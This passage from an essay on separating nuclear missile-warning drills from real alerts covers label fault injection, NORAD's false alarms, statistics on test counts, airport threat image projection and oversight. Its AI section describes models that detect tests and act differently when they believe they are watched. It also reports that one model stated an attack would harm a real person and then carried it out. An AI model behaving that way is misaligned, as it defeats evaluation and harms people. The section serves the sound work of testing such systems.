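| Drop | Delete the label | The screen shows "unknown" and prompts a call to the exercise director | The screen shows the report as real or as exercise |
| Flip | Change "exercise" to "real", or the reverse, without a new signature | The signature check fails and the screen shows "unknown" | The screen shows the false label |
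| Delay | Send the data now and the label 30 seconds later | The screen shows "unknown" until the label arrives | A simulated attack looks real for 30 seconds, and other programs may act on it |
| Duplicate | Send the report twice, with different labels | The software reports the conflict | The software deletes one copy without comparing the labels |

If a chain has six stages and four types of fault can occur at each, there are 24 single faults, and testing each with two kinds of data takes 48 tests. Faults can also coincide. The 24 faults form 276 pairs, which take another 552 tests. The pairs are worth testing because some of NORAD's false missile counts in 1980 were double errors.

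In June 1980 NORAD had no duplicate system, so it tried out its new error-catching software on the live computers, and the software missed the fault. With a duplicate, engineers could have deliberately corrupted a message and seen that the software didn't work, all without alerting anyone.

Fault injection covers only the faults that testers think of. In March 1980, for example, a radar's own software classed a simulated missile as real. Testers who listed only ways to damage a label in transit would have missed that fault.

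### Paired tests for AI components

An AI model may also mishandle a label that arrives intact. Testers can check for this by giving it two inputs that differ in only one detail.

In a label test, testers change only the authenticated label, from exercise to real. The model should still report the same missiles and paths with the same confidence. If its assessment changes, the model has failed, because its performance in exercises is then a poor guide to how it would perform in an attack. However, the actions the system allows the model to take should change with the label. The system has failed if its tools send out an alert order based on exercise data or block one based on real data.

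In a cue test, testers keep the label the same and change only incidental details, such as a scenario name, a suspiciously round number or a remark about grading. Any change in the assessment or the permitted actions, in either direction, is a failure. The only difference allowed is a note from the model telling the exercise director that a detail conflicts with the label. Current models might well fail such a test, because Li and colleagues found that one sentence about grading led two models to classify a task as a test.

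Many models give different answers to the same input, so one mismatched pair is little evidence that the label changed the verdict. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 pairs. In 970 it gives the same verdict under both labels, in 25 it reports an attack only under "real", and in 5 only under "exercise". If the label had no effect, the 30 mismatches should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 times. By contrast, a single failure is enough to reject any of the tools that block actions.

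Testers also need to record the model's actions along with its statements. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 usually stated that an attack would harm a real person, then attacked anyway.

Paired tests can also miss a problem, because a model that recognises both versions as tests may behave equally well in both and differently in a real attack. Using recordings of real launches makes this less likely, but nobody has a recording of a mass attack.

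### Three million trials for one in a million

If a label fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If testers run n trials without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that labels fail less than once in a million times, testers need three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

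The records of real systems are much shorter. The unit that tests the US warning systems runs about 150 tests a year and says that none has gone wrong since 1980. At that rate, 45 years without a failure would give 6,750 clean tests, which is still compatible with one failure in 2,250 tests, or one every 15 years. According to Hayes (2026), in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months. By the same arithmetic, the true rate could have been one loss of contact every nine months.

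A computer that runs one trial a second can finish three million in 35 days, but the rule assumes that the trials are independent. Conventional software that handles a message correctly once will handle the identical message correctly three million times, so the repeats add no evidence. Variations on a scenario add only a little. Suppose testers make 10,000 variants of each of 300 scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 9,999 × 0.1, or about 1,000. The three million trials are then equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones, which support a claim of one failure in 1,000 at best.

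Trials also tend to use the same simulator and team and to take place on quiet days, so a fault that appears only in a crisis will not show up in any of them. A software update can introduce new faults, so testers have to restart their count of trials for whatever it affects. If developers replace an AI model every few months, it may never build up a long record.

### Looking real enough to be fair and fake enough to be safe

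A test can show how a crew would respond to a real attack only if they cannot tell that the attack is simulated, but then they may act on it as if it were real. The same is true of AI models, many of which can recognise tests some of the time.

US Strategic Command's 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapons, which Hayes analyses, calls for tests that are realistic in almost every way except that the launch order is an exercise. Where feasible, a test flight should begin with an exercise version of the launch message, which the crew should decode and authenticate as they would a real one. The armed services then estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out in time. Crews who can see that the order is an exercise may behave differently in a war. Hayes also points out that the command's calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target assumes a valid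 order, so it leaves out orders that crews carry out by mistake.

There are three main ways to test people, each with its own danger:

| Method | What it measures best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Announced drill | Whether crews know the procedure and the equipment works | Crews dismiss a real attack that comes during the drill |
| Unannounced drill | How crews respond to surprise | Crews act on the simulated attack |
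| Fakes in live work, revealed after the response | How often people notice rare threats | The reveal fails, or people learn to recognise the fakes |

The announced test of 6 March 1980 leaked without doing harm, while Hawaii's surprise drill in 2018 ended in a public alert. Organisers could compromise by announcing only the week of a drill. But if the yearly chance of an attack is one in 1,000, a drill that week is about 50,000 times as likely as an attack, so crews would find it very hard to believe that an attack was real.

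Airports use the third method every day and call it threat image projection. The fake device that closed Atlanta's checkpoints in 2006 was one such image. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the fakes also give screeners regular feedback, which real threats almost never provide. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was a fake. The screener then checks the bag's image again with the fake removed, or staff inspect the bag if there was no fake.

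*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers four years of data from a European airport, with 1.2 million fake threat images and 728 screeners. The machines were set to put a fake in 2.9 per cent of bags. To check whether the screeners' scores on the fakes meant anything, Buser and colleagues compared them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who scored better on the fakes also did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in the score, the odds of finding the smuggled item rose by nearly half.

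But screeners found only 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the fakes. One reason may be that fakes are often easy to spot. Buser and colleagues cite Riz à Porta's finding that screeners thought about a third of them looked unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners became more skilled or perhaps because they came to recognise the pictures. A crew that trains on the same few simulated attacks could likewise learn to recognise them without getting better at detecting real ones.

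Simulated attacks may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search a screen for letters that rarely appeared. They added extra trials that contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment, the share of rare targets that students found on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, without a significant increase in false alarms. In another, students looked for two letters but the extra trials contained only one, and they got no better at finding the other. Students searching for letters differ greatly from officers watching for missiles, but the result is a reason to vary simulated attacks widely, since a real attack may not match any of the scenarios.

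The method would be hard to use on live missile warning. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to be tested with about 100 fakes to get a moderately reliable score, meaning that 70 per cent of the differences between screeners' scores reflect real differences in skill. At the airport's rate, about 47 of NORAD's roughly 1,620 missile display conferences in 1979 would have been fake. If five crews had shared these equally, each would have needed more than ten years to reach 100.

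The reveal can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as fakes may assume that a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no fake. A warning officer with the same habit, used to seeing a simulated attack every few weeks, would suspect a fault on reading "not a test". Airports counter this with covert tests that use real objects, but nobody can test a warning crew with a real missile attack. The method is acceptable at airports mainly because the machine reveals the fake before anyone does more than press a button.

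The conflict is much easier to manage for AI components. Engineers can run a second copy of a model on the same live data, add simulated attacks to that copy's input and leave its output disconnected. The people in charge know it is a test, but the model's input doesn't need a label saying so. The model could still distinguish a poor simulation from real data. AI agents are harder to test this way because testers also have to simulate the responses to the agents' actions.

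### Who does the checking?

In the US, one office is responsible for the architecture and procedures of missile warning. Hayes, in an analysis of the 2011 warning instruction, describes how the office strictly controls them through Operations Review Boards and Configuration Control Boards, so that nobody changes one part without considering the others. The same office argues for new warning equipment, so it may be slow to find fault with equipment it has championed. The boards also need money to act on what they find, and NORAD lacked that money when it asked for a separate test computer.

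The 2011 instruction defines several kinds of reporting error, including false reports, missed events, double releases and wrong classifications. None is specific to exercise data, so a leaked drill would presumably count as a false report, along with natural false alarms and software faults. Anyone who wanted to know the leak rate would have to count leaks separately. The instruction also refers to ten measures of effectiveness, but the released version conceals them.

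The 2020 testing instruction has stricter rules on evidence, which warning exercises could borrow. Each service must record its test results and the reasons for failures in enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculations. A service that cannot run enough tests must request a waiver that states the risk and estimates how large a decline it could still detect. The performance standards, however, are lower than separation would need. Hayes reports that for one radio link to the missile silos, 99 per cent connectivity is fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent is unacceptable. A link can fail once in 100 times if others back it up, but if drill labels failed that often, a system with 1,000 injections a year would let ten drills pass as real alerts.

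Incident reports would be most useful if they included cases where a label failed without causing an alarm. If other safeguards catch 99 lost labels in 100, a log of every lost label grows a hundred times faster than a log of alarms. Staff will report their own mistakes only if it is safe to do so. NASA has collected confidential reports from US pilots since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish pilots for honest mistakes they report this way. The Hawaii officer refused to speak to federal investigators and lost his job. Public data on military warning is now scarce, and according to Hayes, nothing available today matches the counts of conferences that the United States released for the years around 1980.

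Outside inspectors have checked NORAD's computers before. Hart and Goldwater, and later GAO, found weaknesses that NORAD's own staff had not been able to get repaired. Inspectors today would need security clearance and access to the logs. They would also need the right to choose which faults to inject, because engineers who know the test in advance can prepare for it. They should also compare the switches and cables with the official diagrams. If the software had a proof like seL4's, inspectors could have an independent program check the proof and examine its assumptions themselves.

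Rival states have a reason to care how well each other's systems separate drills from real alerts, since a drill mistaken for an attack in one country could end in missiles fired at another. They also have less reason to cheat than in arms control, because a state that hides a flaw in its separation is the first to be misled by it. A government might still exaggerate how reliable its separation is, out of embarrassment or to avoid telling an enemy where its system is weak.

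Hayes argues that nuclear-armed states should share their warning procedures, and notes that they lack even a common vocabulary for them. The United States has already released the exercise preface and the rules for cancelling false reports without revealing how well its sensors work. States could also exchange yearly totals of injections and lost labels, or invite each other's engineers to damage labels on a demonstration system fed with invented data. The visitors could not be sure the real system ran the same software, but they would learn how their hosts had designed it.

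A state could prove after an alarm that it had planned a drill, without having announced the drill beforehand. It would put the exercise schedule and a long random number through a one-way mathematical function and give its rivals the result, a short string of characters from which they could not work out the schedule. After an alarm, it would disclose the schedule and the random number, and the rivals could repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody had changed the schedule. This would show that the state had scheduled a drill, but not that the drill was innocent, since Egypt could have done the same for the manoeuvres that hid its preparations to attack Israel in October 1973.

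When Brezhnev asked for an explanation of the November 1979 alarm, the US government replied with a rebuke. Two years later, GAO described the cause and the new test site in a public report to Congress.
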